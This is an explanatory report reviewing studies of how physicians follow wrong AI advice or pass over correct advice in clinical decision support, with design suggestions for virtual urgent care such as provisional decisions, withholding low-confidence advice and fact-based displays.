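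Two other experiments used clinicians' unaided performance as the baseline, which is closer to what a clinic needs to know. In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed hospitalized patients from written cases. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with an ordinary AI model that explained its predictions, and fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased model. The explanations did not prevent the fall, even though they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

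The other experiment concerned omission errors, where the AI fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes how ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. The sample was small and the researchers chose a set of cases on which the AI erred unusually often, but the drop resembles the one in Skitka's cockpit experiment.

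Sánchez also reports an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels, so some of physicians' tendency to follow wrong advice may have little to do with AI. If so, a clinic that replaced the AI with a second physician's written opinion would still have some of the same problem.

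### Approving a draft the AI has written

In text-based telehealth, a physician may read a patient's message and an AI-drafted reply, then send the reply. Errors can reach the patient particularly easily this way, because leaving the draft unchanged amounts to accepting it.

Biro and colleagues simulated this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the exercise. The physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained significant errors:

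- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty AI drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Only five dealt with the ketoacidosis that a draft had missed. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

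Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. They may have softened a sentence or added a greeting. A clinic that treats edits as evidence of careful review would have counted these drafts as carefully reviewed.

The reports describe no comparison group that wrote replies from scratch. Some physicians might have overlooked the possible blood clot even when writing from scratch, so the 66.6% measures how often errors got through, not how often the AI caused them. The same caution applies to Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation in Madrid, where physicians often reached the AI's wrong diagnosis without having seen it.

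### Time pressure and experience

Urgent care physicians work quickly, and they may rely on AI more when they are rushed. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of time pressure with 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them pathologists. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

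The researchers used a real model's errors instead of planting their own. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because 25% is the minimum for a particular DNA test.

In 38 of the 560 assessments made with the AI (about 7%), an expert moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. With so few cases, a true increase of about four percentage points under the countdown could have gone undetected.

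Time pressure did seem to make the errors larger. The final estimate was off by an average of 19.4 percentage points in the 19 cases without a countdown and 27.8 in the 19 cases with one. Across all images, experts also moved further toward the AI's number under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown on each decision is an imperfect model of the time pressure pathologists face, and the same applies to physicians with a full waiting list in urgent care.

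With the AI, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average, but their decisions about the DNA test got slightly worse when they switched to agree with it. When experts' estimates crossed the decision threshold to the AI's side, their decisions went from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times.

Some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway. An expert who estimates 24% one week could easily say 27% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without the AI.

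Reliance fell modestly with experience, by 0.06 on the same scale from 0 to 1 for each step up from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a physician's confidence in a decision made with the AI offers little reassurance.

The mammography experiment found a larger difference between novices and experts. When the AI's suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 19.8% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and very experienced ones 45.5%. The very experienced group graded 82% correctly when the suggestions were right.

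### Why the rates run from 7% to more than half

Much of the spread comes from the denominator. The 17 right answers that physicians abandoned in the CORA study can produce almost any rate:

| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All decisions | 17 / 736 | 2.3% |
| Decisions where the physician was first right | 17 / 521 | 3.3% |
| Decisions where CORA was wrong | 17 / 92 | 18.5% |
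| Decisions where the physician was first right and CORA wrong | 17 / 48 | 35.4% |
| The same, when a passage also seemed supportive | 15 / 23 | 65.2% |

The 7% from pathology is a share of all assessments made with the AI, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The comparable figure for CORA is 2.3%. Rosbach and colleagues note that a 2012 review of earlier decision aids found 6% to 11%. These figures are not directly comparable with the radiologists' 55% to 80%, which count errors only among mammograms with a wrong suggestion and include mistakes that the radiologists would have made unaided.

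The experiments also differed in design:

| Study | How often the advice was wrong | Had the physician answered first? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% of decisions | Yes, moments earlier | Abandoned 35.4% of right answers when CORA was wrong |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | Not required | Scored 14.0 points lower than with sound advice |
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 drafts | No | Missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts |
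| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of the images | Yes, at least two weeks earlier | Switched from right to wrong in 7% of all assessments |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40, after 10 that were right | No | Graded 55% to 80% wrongly when the suggestion was wrong |

Frequent errors do more total damage, but they also give people more chances to notice that the advice is unreliable. When errors are rare, people stop looking for them. Biro and colleagues suspected that this happened in their simulation, where 14 of the 18 drafts were fine. An AI that is wrong in 20% of visits and misleads physicians in 35% of those would mislead them in 7 of every 100 visits. An AI that is wrong in 2% of visits and misleads physicians in 80% of those would mislead them in fewer than 2 of every 100. The second AI is safer, even though its physicians follow a much larger share of the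 wrong advice they receive, which is the usual measure.

Trust built up beforehand probably has a similar effect. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system before the wrong suggestions appeared. A physician who has used an AI for six months without noticing a mistake has had much longer to build that trust.

Physicians who answer before seeing the AI's advice might be less likely to follow wrong advice, because they have their own decision to compare with it. The highest rates in the table come from studies without a first answer, but those studies differ in too many other ways to show that this is the reason. *From Tool to Teammate* made a more direct comparison between clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own and clinicians who saw it afterwards. Those who saw it first scored 3.0 points higher,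 a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). But this is an overall score, so it doesn't show whether the group that saw the AI first both corrected more mistakes and abandoned more right answers.

### What carries over to virtual urgent care

The tendency to follow wrong AI advice very likely carries over to virtual urgent care. Physicians followed such advice in several specialties and countries, even when they had training or long experience, or were free to ignore the AI.

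The size of the effect does not carry over to clinical practice. Sánchez makes this point about the mammography experiment, in which the AI was simulated, its errors were far more frequent than those of systems in clinical use, and nobody's health depended on the answer. Researchers who plant errors also decide how hard those errors are to spot. A real AI's mistakes might be more obvious, or they might come mostly in cases where the physician is also unsure.

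Unlike most of these participants, an urgent care physician can ask the patient questions. If the AI suggests a simple bladder infection, the physician can ask about fever and back pain, but may not do so after accepting the suggestion.

With these reservations, the formula can show what would be at stake in such a clinic. In the 461 visits, adjudicators judged the AI recommendation acceptable (optimal or reasonable) and the physician's decision unacceptable in 15.2%. The reverse was true in about 8.3%. Suppose physicians saw every recommendation and relied on it as the dermatology physicians relied on CORA. The share of acceptable decisions would then rise by about 7 percentage points:

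(15.2% × 64.3%) − (8.3% × 35.4%) = 6.8 points

Even so, in about 3 visits out of 100, a physician would abandon an acceptable decision for a bad one. If RSR were 20% instead of 64.6%, this would happen in nearly 7 visits out of 100, and the overall gain would shrink to about 3 points. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, partly because some of the Cedars-Sinai physicians may have read the advice before making the decisions that the adjudicators graded.

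A clinic that wants to measure its own RSR can't plant wrong advice in real visits without endangering patients, so it has to wait for the AI to make errors. To estimate an RSR of around 65% to within 10 points either way, it would need about 88 visits in which the physician's initial decision was right and the AI's advice was wrong. If such visits make up 8.3% of the total, the clinic would need roughly 1,060 visits, or 11 weeks at the pace of Cedars-Sinai Connect. In every visit, the physician would have to record a decision before seeing the advice, and adjudicators would have to judge both the decision and the advice.

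## Measuring how often physicians pass over correct advice

Physicians who ignore the AI completely avoid over-reliance, but their patients gain nothing from the AI. Under-reliance is also harder to notice than over-reliance, because it looks like an ordinary mistake. If our patient's physician skips a urine culture that the AI recommended, her record looks the same as one from a clinic with no AI.

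In an experiment that records first answers, the rate of under-reliance is 1 − RAIR. The dermatology physicians who used CORA had a RAIR of 64.3%, so they left uncorrected 35.7% of the mistakes that its answers could have fixed. A working clinic seldom has a first answer or a known right one. Researchers can instead sample cases in which the clinician saw the advice and ask three questions about each:

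1. Was the advice good?
2. Did the clinician follow it fully, partly or not at all?
3. Did the clinician have a good reason for that response?

Under-reliance means a clinician did not follow good advice and had no good reason to reject it. Cases where physicians at Cedars-Sinai omitted tests or referrals can't be counted as under-reliance, because nobody knows whether those physicians had seen the advice.

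### A thousand red alerts in Kenya

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) asked these questions as part of a randomised trial in 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

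AI Consult uses the language model GPT-4o to check the record as the officer fills it in, and shows a red alert when it detects a critical problem. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the panel considered 71.6% of these responses unjustified.

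That last figure does not mean that officers ignored 71.6% of the advice. The counts in the trial's flow diagram give a fuller picture. (Good advice here means advice that the panel judged definitely or mostly safe and appropriate.)

| Officer's response | Good advice | Neutral advice | Unsafe or inappropriate advice | Responses the panel found unjustified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed fully | 180 | 6 | 9 | 15 of 195 |
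| Followed partly | 532 | 25 | 16 | 487 of 573 |
| Not followed | 206 | 9 | 17 | 214 of 232 |
| Total | 918 | 40 | 42 | 716 of 1,000 |

Officers completely ignored good advice in 206 of 918 cases (22%). In about two-thirds of the unjustified responses, they followed the advice partially, and counting these as under-reliance too raises the rate to between 69% and 75%. A study should report partial following separately, because it could mean that an officer acted on the urgent half of an alert and left the rest, or that they changed something trivial.

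Officers ignored 40% of the unsafe or inappropriate advice and 22% of the good advice, so they could apparently tell the two apart to some extent. But the bad alerts were a small sample of 42, and officers followed 25 of them at least partly.

An earlier review of the tool's first version seems to show the reverse. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians examine 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers had requested advice. They report that officers acted on 22% of beneficial advice and 58% of harmful advice.

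The gap between 22% and 58% probably exaggerates any preference for bad advice, because the review counted helpful and harmful advice differently. The 22% appears to be 118 of the 547 visits in which the officer's first notes raised a safety concern, and a visit counted only if the advice reduced the risk. Harmful advice counted as followed if any of it appeared in the final record. The researchers audited the most serious harmful recommendations and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer who changed nothing after such advice would seem to have followed it.

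### Better notes, similar outcomes

The trial's panel also graded 2,000 visits without knowing which officers had used the AI. The odds that the record contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Some of this improvement may be only in the notes, since officers could copy the tool's suggestions into them. The researchers found no clear difference in several specific decisions, including correct antibiotic use and starting treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure, though some of those comparisons involved few patients.

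The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, having a missed diagnosis and dying. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, however, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

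The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions because the two groups of officers did not work in the same mix of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the comparison group. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. These invented numbers show what an uneven mix can do:

| Invented clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
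| --- | --- | --- |
| Sicker patients | 64 of 2,000 (3.2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) |

The AI prevents a fifth of failures in each clinic but looks harmful when the clinics are combined, because most of the patients treated with it came from the clinic where failure is common. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing officers within the same clinic. The Kenyan adjustment also allowed for differences between individual officers, which could explain part of the reversal. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but its interval includes the possibility of no effect, so the trial did not establish that the AI prevented failures.

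The trial also did not rule out a modest benefit. With about 94 failures in a group, chance alone can easily add or remove 19, about as many as a tool that prevented a fifth of failures would remove. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to about 1.55%, roughly what the adjusted estimate implies, would take about 40,000 patients, with the same allowance for differences between officers.

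The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts the number at more than 100,000 for hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer still. In it, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment. For those patients, even a large improvement in the officer's reasoning may make no measurable difference. The similar outcomes therefore don't show that ignoring the alerts was harmless.

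The Kenyan rates should not be applied to US telehealth. Clinical officers have less training than physicians but can examine patients in person, and 38% of the trial's patients were under 18. AI Consult also comments on what the officer has already written, whereas the recommendation at Cedars-Sinai Connect is ready before the call. US physicians might depart from the advice more often, either for sound reasons or because they are more confident. The method of grading the alerts would work in either setting.

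### What happened when the clinics pushed for better use

Before the trial, Korom and colleagues studied the same tool across 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. Independent physicians graded a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had received alerts. In the main study period, clinicians with alerts made, in relative terms, 32% fewer errors in taking the history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The published figures imply that treatment errors remained common, falling from about 57% of visits to about 49%. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

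The benefit was much smaller in the first month, when clinicians had received training but little follow-up. Treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the alerts, and the interval included no effect. Penda also tracked how many visits were "left in red," meaning that the AI's last response on some part of the visit was still a red alert. Showing the alerts made little difference to this rate at first, since it started at 35% to 40% both for clinicians who received them and for those for whom the AI ran unseen.

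Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool, coached clinicians individually and told each one how their rate compared with their peers'. It also fixed delays that had made the advice arrive late. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with alerts and stayed at about 40% among those without them. Because several things changed at around the same time, nobody can say which mattered most. But under-reliance depended on more than the quality of the advice.

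The share of visits left in red can fall without care improving, because clinicians can clear a red alert either by correcting a mistake or by changing the record until the alert goes away. Among the clinicians who left the fewest visits in red, the rate fell from 20% to zero. A clinician at zero has cleared every red alert, including any that were wrong, so rewarding a low rate may replace under-reliance on the AI with deference to it. At Penda, the drop in graded errors suggests that many of the changes were improvements.

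### Correct advice about sore throats

In the telehealth experiment on strep throat, all of the advice was correct, so its quality was not in dispute. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, recruited 121 US providers, of whom 48 were physicians and most of the others were physician assistants. Each provider used the Centor score to judge four written cases with throat photographs, then judged four more with a mock AI that displayed one of three kinds of supporting information, chosen at random.

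| Support | Strep cases identified | Negative cases identified | Trust (out of 7) | Negative cases sent for a test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centor score | 10% | 75% | 4.95 | 30% |
| AI with its accuracy figures | 62% | 77% | 4.65 | 45% |
| AI with the signs it relied on | 60% | 65% | 4.62 | 51% |
| AI with similar images | 62% | 90% | 4.82 | 40% |

Providers identified far more strep cases with the AI. But they rejected 24% to 37% of its predictions, depending on the version, and every rejection was a mistake. They trusted the first two versions of the AI significantly less than the Centor score, and tested significantly more when using them. Neither difference was significant for the version with similar images.

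The improvement in predictions is probably exaggerated. Even for the true strep cases, the Centor score showed only an 11% to 17% chance of strep, so a provider who trusted it would reasonably have answered "negative," whereas the AI displayed "positive." Providers also always used the Centor score before the AI, and on different cases.

The extra tests are debatable evidence of under-reliance, because the providers did not know that the AI was always right, and a real system would miss some infections. Ordering a throat swab is a reasonable way to check an unfamiliar tool, although it requires the in-person visit that telehealth was meant to avoid. Gomez and colleagues could not measure whether the same caution would have protected patients from wrong advice, because the AI never gave any.

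### The 2024 trial of GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known result that people attribute to under-reliance. In this trial of 50 US physicians in late 2023, those with GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

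Some physicians may never have received the answer that GPT-4 gave the researchers, in which case they could not have passed over it. When GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers gave it the full case and a carefully developed prompt, while the physicians decided for themselves what to ask. Fourteen of the 50 physicians had used such a chatbot once or never. Sánchez notes that the trial did not test whether physicians dismissed correct suggestions, asked poor questions or stuck to their first idea.

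The scoring may also have favored the model. Physicians earned points for writing out the findings for and against each diagnosis, which a chatbot does readily and a physician with about ten minutes per case may cut short. To measure under-reliance, the researchers would have had to check whether each chat contained a correct suggestion and whether the physician used it.

### Why clinicians leave good advice unused

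Alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts after seeing too many unimportant ones, is the most familiar explanation. Penda had good reason to worry about it, because in early tests AI Consult kept showing red alerts about missing details of the patient's history, and a software fault caused a new alert to appear when a clinician acknowledged an earlier one. Penda raised the alert threshold and fixed the fault. Still, about 45% to 50% of visits in the comparison group would have started with a red alert if clinicians could have seen it.

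The share of visits left in red fell as the weeks passed. Fatigue alone doesn't explain this, because it should have made clinicians ignore more alerts over time. But among the clinicians who left the most visits in red, the rate rose again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had generally disengaged.

Timing better explains some ignored alerts. Penda first intended to run the AI when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had collected the drugs. The record then shows a correct alert and no change, even though the clinician had no practical chance to act on it.

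Medically correct advice can also be impractical in a particular clinic. In interviews about the first version of the tool, reported in Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues' *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (2026), clinicians at Penda described recommendations for drugs not sold in Kenya and tests their clinics did not normally do. Some advice differed from national guidelines, and the AI once mistook a cough syrup for an antibiotic. But in Agweyu and colleagues' review of that version, physicians found only seven of 1,469 responses poorly suited to the patient's circumstances. Impractical advice therefore can't directly explain most of what clinicians ignored, though a few bad experiences may have made them less attentive to the rest.

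Confidence also mattered, as clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that they often did not consult the tool when a case looked familiar. This wouldn't count as an override, since they never saw the advice, but patients could lose the same benefit. Approval ratings are a poor guide to how often clinicians use the advice. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated, but they changed nothing in 62% of the 1,469 visits reviewed.

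Patients' wishes are the hardest explanation to assess. Patients paid cash for more than four in ten visits in the 2025 study, so some may have declined a recommended test because of its price. Neither that study nor the trial reports how often this happened. In a US virtual clinic, a patient might also refuse a test because it means taking time off work.

### When an override is right and the grader disagrees

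Suppose the AI recommends a urine culture for our patient's recurrent infection, but she tells her physician on the call that another clinic took one yesterday. The physician sensibly does not order a second culture, but forgets to record why. A grader who sees only the AI recommendation and the record would mark the override as unjustified, because the advice was good and the record shows no culture.

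The Kenyan panel may have made this kind of mistake, because it seldom accepted any reason for ignoring an alert. It found only 18 of the 232 complete refusals justified. In 17 of the 232, it had judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate, so if it excused all 17, it excused just one of the other 215. Similarly, officers fully followed good advice 180 times, and the panel found full following justified 180 times. The panel could have reached almost the same totals by asking only whether the officer had followed good advice or refused bad advice, so its third grade may contain little information about officers' reasons.

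The panel had also read the AI's advice before judging the officer's response. Graders can have automation bias too, and a fluent, plausible alert can make any departure from it look careless.

The 2025 study provides a check on this because its graders judged visits without seeing the alerts. They found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment alert was still red at the end, compared with 34% where it was green. But they found no treatment error in the other 32% of those red-alert visits, and no diagnostic error in 54% of visits where the diagnosis alert stayed red. Errors in the choice of tests were about as common after a red alert as after a green one. When two graders rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29).

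Many of the overrides in Kenya were therefore probably wrong, but the 71.6% figure is too uncertain to use as a rate of under-reliance. The narrower figure of 22% is also uncertain, because the records may omit good reasons officers had for ignoring the advice. If officers had such reasons in half of the cases where they ignored good advice, the true rate would be 11%.

Researchers could narrow this range by having graders judge the decision before they see the AI's advice, and by letting them answer "cannot tell." They could also ask clinicians about a sample of their overrides within a day or two. Clinicians may invent reasons afterwards, as Skitka's pilots "remembered" warning signs that had not been there, so researchers should check the answers against a recording of the visit if there is one.

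## Designing the visit so that the physician's review can catch errors

Physicians follow some wrong AI advice and don't use some correct advice, and a clinic can influence both by how it arranges the visit. Most of the evidence on these arrangements comes from written cases rather than real visits, so a clinic that adopts one should also know how to tell if it is failing.

### When the AI should stay silent

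When the AI at Cedars-Sinai Connect estimates a mid-range chance that a patient needs emergency care, it gives only a prompt to consider that care. This happened in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records (20.8%). Zeltzer and colleagues explain that the rule preserves the physician's independent judgment when the urgency is unclear and the AI may be less helpful.

The rule depends on the AI being calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match what happens. Of the patients it gives a 30% chance of needing an emergency department, about 30% should turn out to need one. Here is an example using an invented clinic with 1,000 visits.

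| AI's estimate | Visits | What the physician sees | Emergencies if the AI is calibrated | Emergencies if it underestimates low risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 800 | Full recommendation | 16 | 48 |
| 30% | 180 | Only the prompt about emergency care | 54 | 54 |
| 90% | 20 | Full recommendation | 18 | 18 |

In the last column, the true risk in the first group is 6% instead of 2%. The AI withholds its recommendation in 180 visits either way, so the clinic could not detect the fault from the withholding rate. It could do so only by following up patients the AI classified as safe. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because an AI that gave all 1,000 patients the average risk of 8.8% would be calibrated but could not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

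The K Health rule covers only uncertainty about urgency. For our patient with repeated bladder infections, the AI might have very high confidence that she can stay at home but low confidence about whether she has a bladder infection or a vaginal one, and the full recommendation would still appear. A clinic could add a second threshold for the diagnosis, but physicians would then go without the AI's help in more visits.

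Withholding low-confidence recommendations can also make the remaining advice look safer than it is. Physicians who know the AI does this may assume that anything it displays is reliable. Yet the adjudicators rated about 14% of the full recommendations inadequate or potentially harmful. The AI's most common error in the disputed visits was an unnecessary emergency referral, so it made mistakes even on the question that the rule screens for. Nobody has measured whether withholding some recommendations makes physicians less careful with the rest. Telling physicians the error rate of the advice they see would be a simple precaution.

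Some evidence supports withholding AI advice in some cases. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about a randomised study of 227 radiologists. AI assistance did not improve their average accuracy. It worked best when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made performance worse. Rajpurkar proposed showing advice only when the clinician is unsure. That would suit hard cases, but it would do little for a physician who considers urinary infections trivial and feels sure that a culture is unnecessary.

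The clearest sign that a withholding rule is failing is a missed emergency among the visits with full recommendations.

### Whether the physician answers first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, is the best test so far of whether physicians should answer before they see the AI's advice. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers.

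| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). They also averaged 57 seconds less per case, though this difference was not statistically significant.

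These results support showing the AI's opinion first if the aim is a high average score, but they provide much less evidence about catching errors. The AI alone scored higher than the physicians did without it, so physicians could raise their scores simply by relying on it, and the researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice. In the second-opinion group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after physicians saw the AI's answer. The same changes can't be counted for the first-opinion group because nobody knows what those physicians would have answered alone.

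The order can also make the AI less independent of the physician, and so less useful for catching mistakes. Physicians in the second-opinion group pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time in that group, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues found that the physician's input sometimes influenced the model even when they had told the model to disregard it. Cedars-Sinai Connect can easily avoid this problem because its AI recommendation is fixed before the call. The clinic would only have to hide the recommendation until the physician had entered a provisional decision.

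Other research doesn't settle which order is better. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without it. They answered before seeing the AI's advice and rarely abandoned a right answer afterward. But the dermatology physicians who used CORA also answered first, and they gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong.

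For urgent care, a short provisional decision seems worthwhile, mainly because it makes errors visible. It should take seconds, since a physician with a full waiting list will work around anything longer. Even in Everett and colleagues' supervised sessions, six of the 43 physicians in the second-opinion group did not follow the procedure in every case. The step has become a formality if physicians enter "UTI" for every urinary complaint before the patient has spoken, or if provisional decisions almost never differ from final ones.

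### What to show with the diagnosis

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested how the format of AI advice affects physicians. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% CI) | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
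| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| A ranked list of five, each with a short justification | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges cover wrong diagnoses with correct and incorrect explanations.)

The last column shows that radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning gave its wrong diagnosis less often than those who saw a ranked list, but about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation. This only partly supports Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognize the AI's mistakes.

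Part of the reasoning format's advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often when asked to reason step by step. The format still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this. Another analysis, limited to cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, found no significant advantage, but it left out many of the cases where the format could have made a difference. GPT-4 was also wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not always on the same ones. The list may have done badly partly because its mistakes were more tempting to accept.

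The result for the list still matters because K Health's 2023 version showed clinicians up to five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five creates an illusion of completeness, so physicians stop looking for a sixth. If our patient's list contained a bladder infection, two vaginal infections and a sexually transmitted infection, it might seem thorough enough to keep the physician from considering a kidney problem.

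The reasons an AI gives can also persuade physicians of something false. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which AI explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses even though the explanations contained errors. It also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The CORA study showed that citations carry a similar risk.

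A safer display would list the facts behind the recommendation so that the physician can check them against the patient's account. For our patient, it could read: "Burning since yesterday. Two infections this year. Sulfa allergy. Fever: not asked." The last item may be the most useful, because a fluent explanation would tend to hide the fact that the patient wasn't asked about fever. The display is also quick to read, whereas the step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words. A confidence figure is worth adding only if the clinic has checked its calibration. Researchers have not yet tested a display like this in virtual urgent care. If physicians accept wrong recommendations nearly as often as right ones, the display isn't helping them judge the advice.

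### How strongly to interrupt

A passive panel, like the one at Cedars-Sinai Connect in 2024, doesn't interrupt physicians, but they can miss it. A traffic light, like the one in the Nairobi clinics, shows at a glance whether there is something to read. A required response holds up the visit until the physician accepts the advice or gives a reason for rejecting it.

Requiring a response makes physicians notice the advice but can't make them think about it. The Nairobi clinics required clinicians to acknowledge red alerts, and clinicians there still disregarded good advice. Frequent interruptions also cause alert fatigue. If Cedars-Sinai Connect had required a response whenever the physician's decision differed from the AI's recommendation, it would have interrupted physicians in 43% of visits, or about nine times in a day of 20 visits. In at least half of those visits, the adjudicators did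 not rate the AI's advice higher than the physician's decision, so the interruption would have brought no improvement.

Interrupting the physician is easiest to justify when the possible harm is serious and the physician can check the facts quickly, such as when a patient is prescribed a drug despite a recorded allergy to it or is told to stay home despite signs of an emergency. For a missing urine culture, it should be enough to highlight the omission and let the physician decline the test with a one-click reason.

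Alerts about disagreement also miss cases in which the physician has adopted the AI's mistake. The physician's decision and the AI recommendation were both inadequate or worse in 5.4% of the 461 visits, and these alerts would have missed every case in which both shared the same error. The allergy check should therefore run on the final order, whoever suggested the drug, and use a fixed rule instead of the model that made the recommendation. If physicians dismiss alerts within a second or two, or give the same reason for nearly every override, the clinic is interrupting them too often.

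### What the physician should ask again

Because the AI has already questioned the patient, the physician has more time to talk but is also tempted to treat the history as finished. In about seven of the 461 visits, the adjudicators preferred the physician's decision because the patient's story was inconsistent or had changed between the chat and the video call. In about five more, the physician could see that the AI's diagnosis was wrong. Together, these are about one visit in 38. If checking the history takes a minute per visit, that is just under 40 minutes of physicians' time for each such case.

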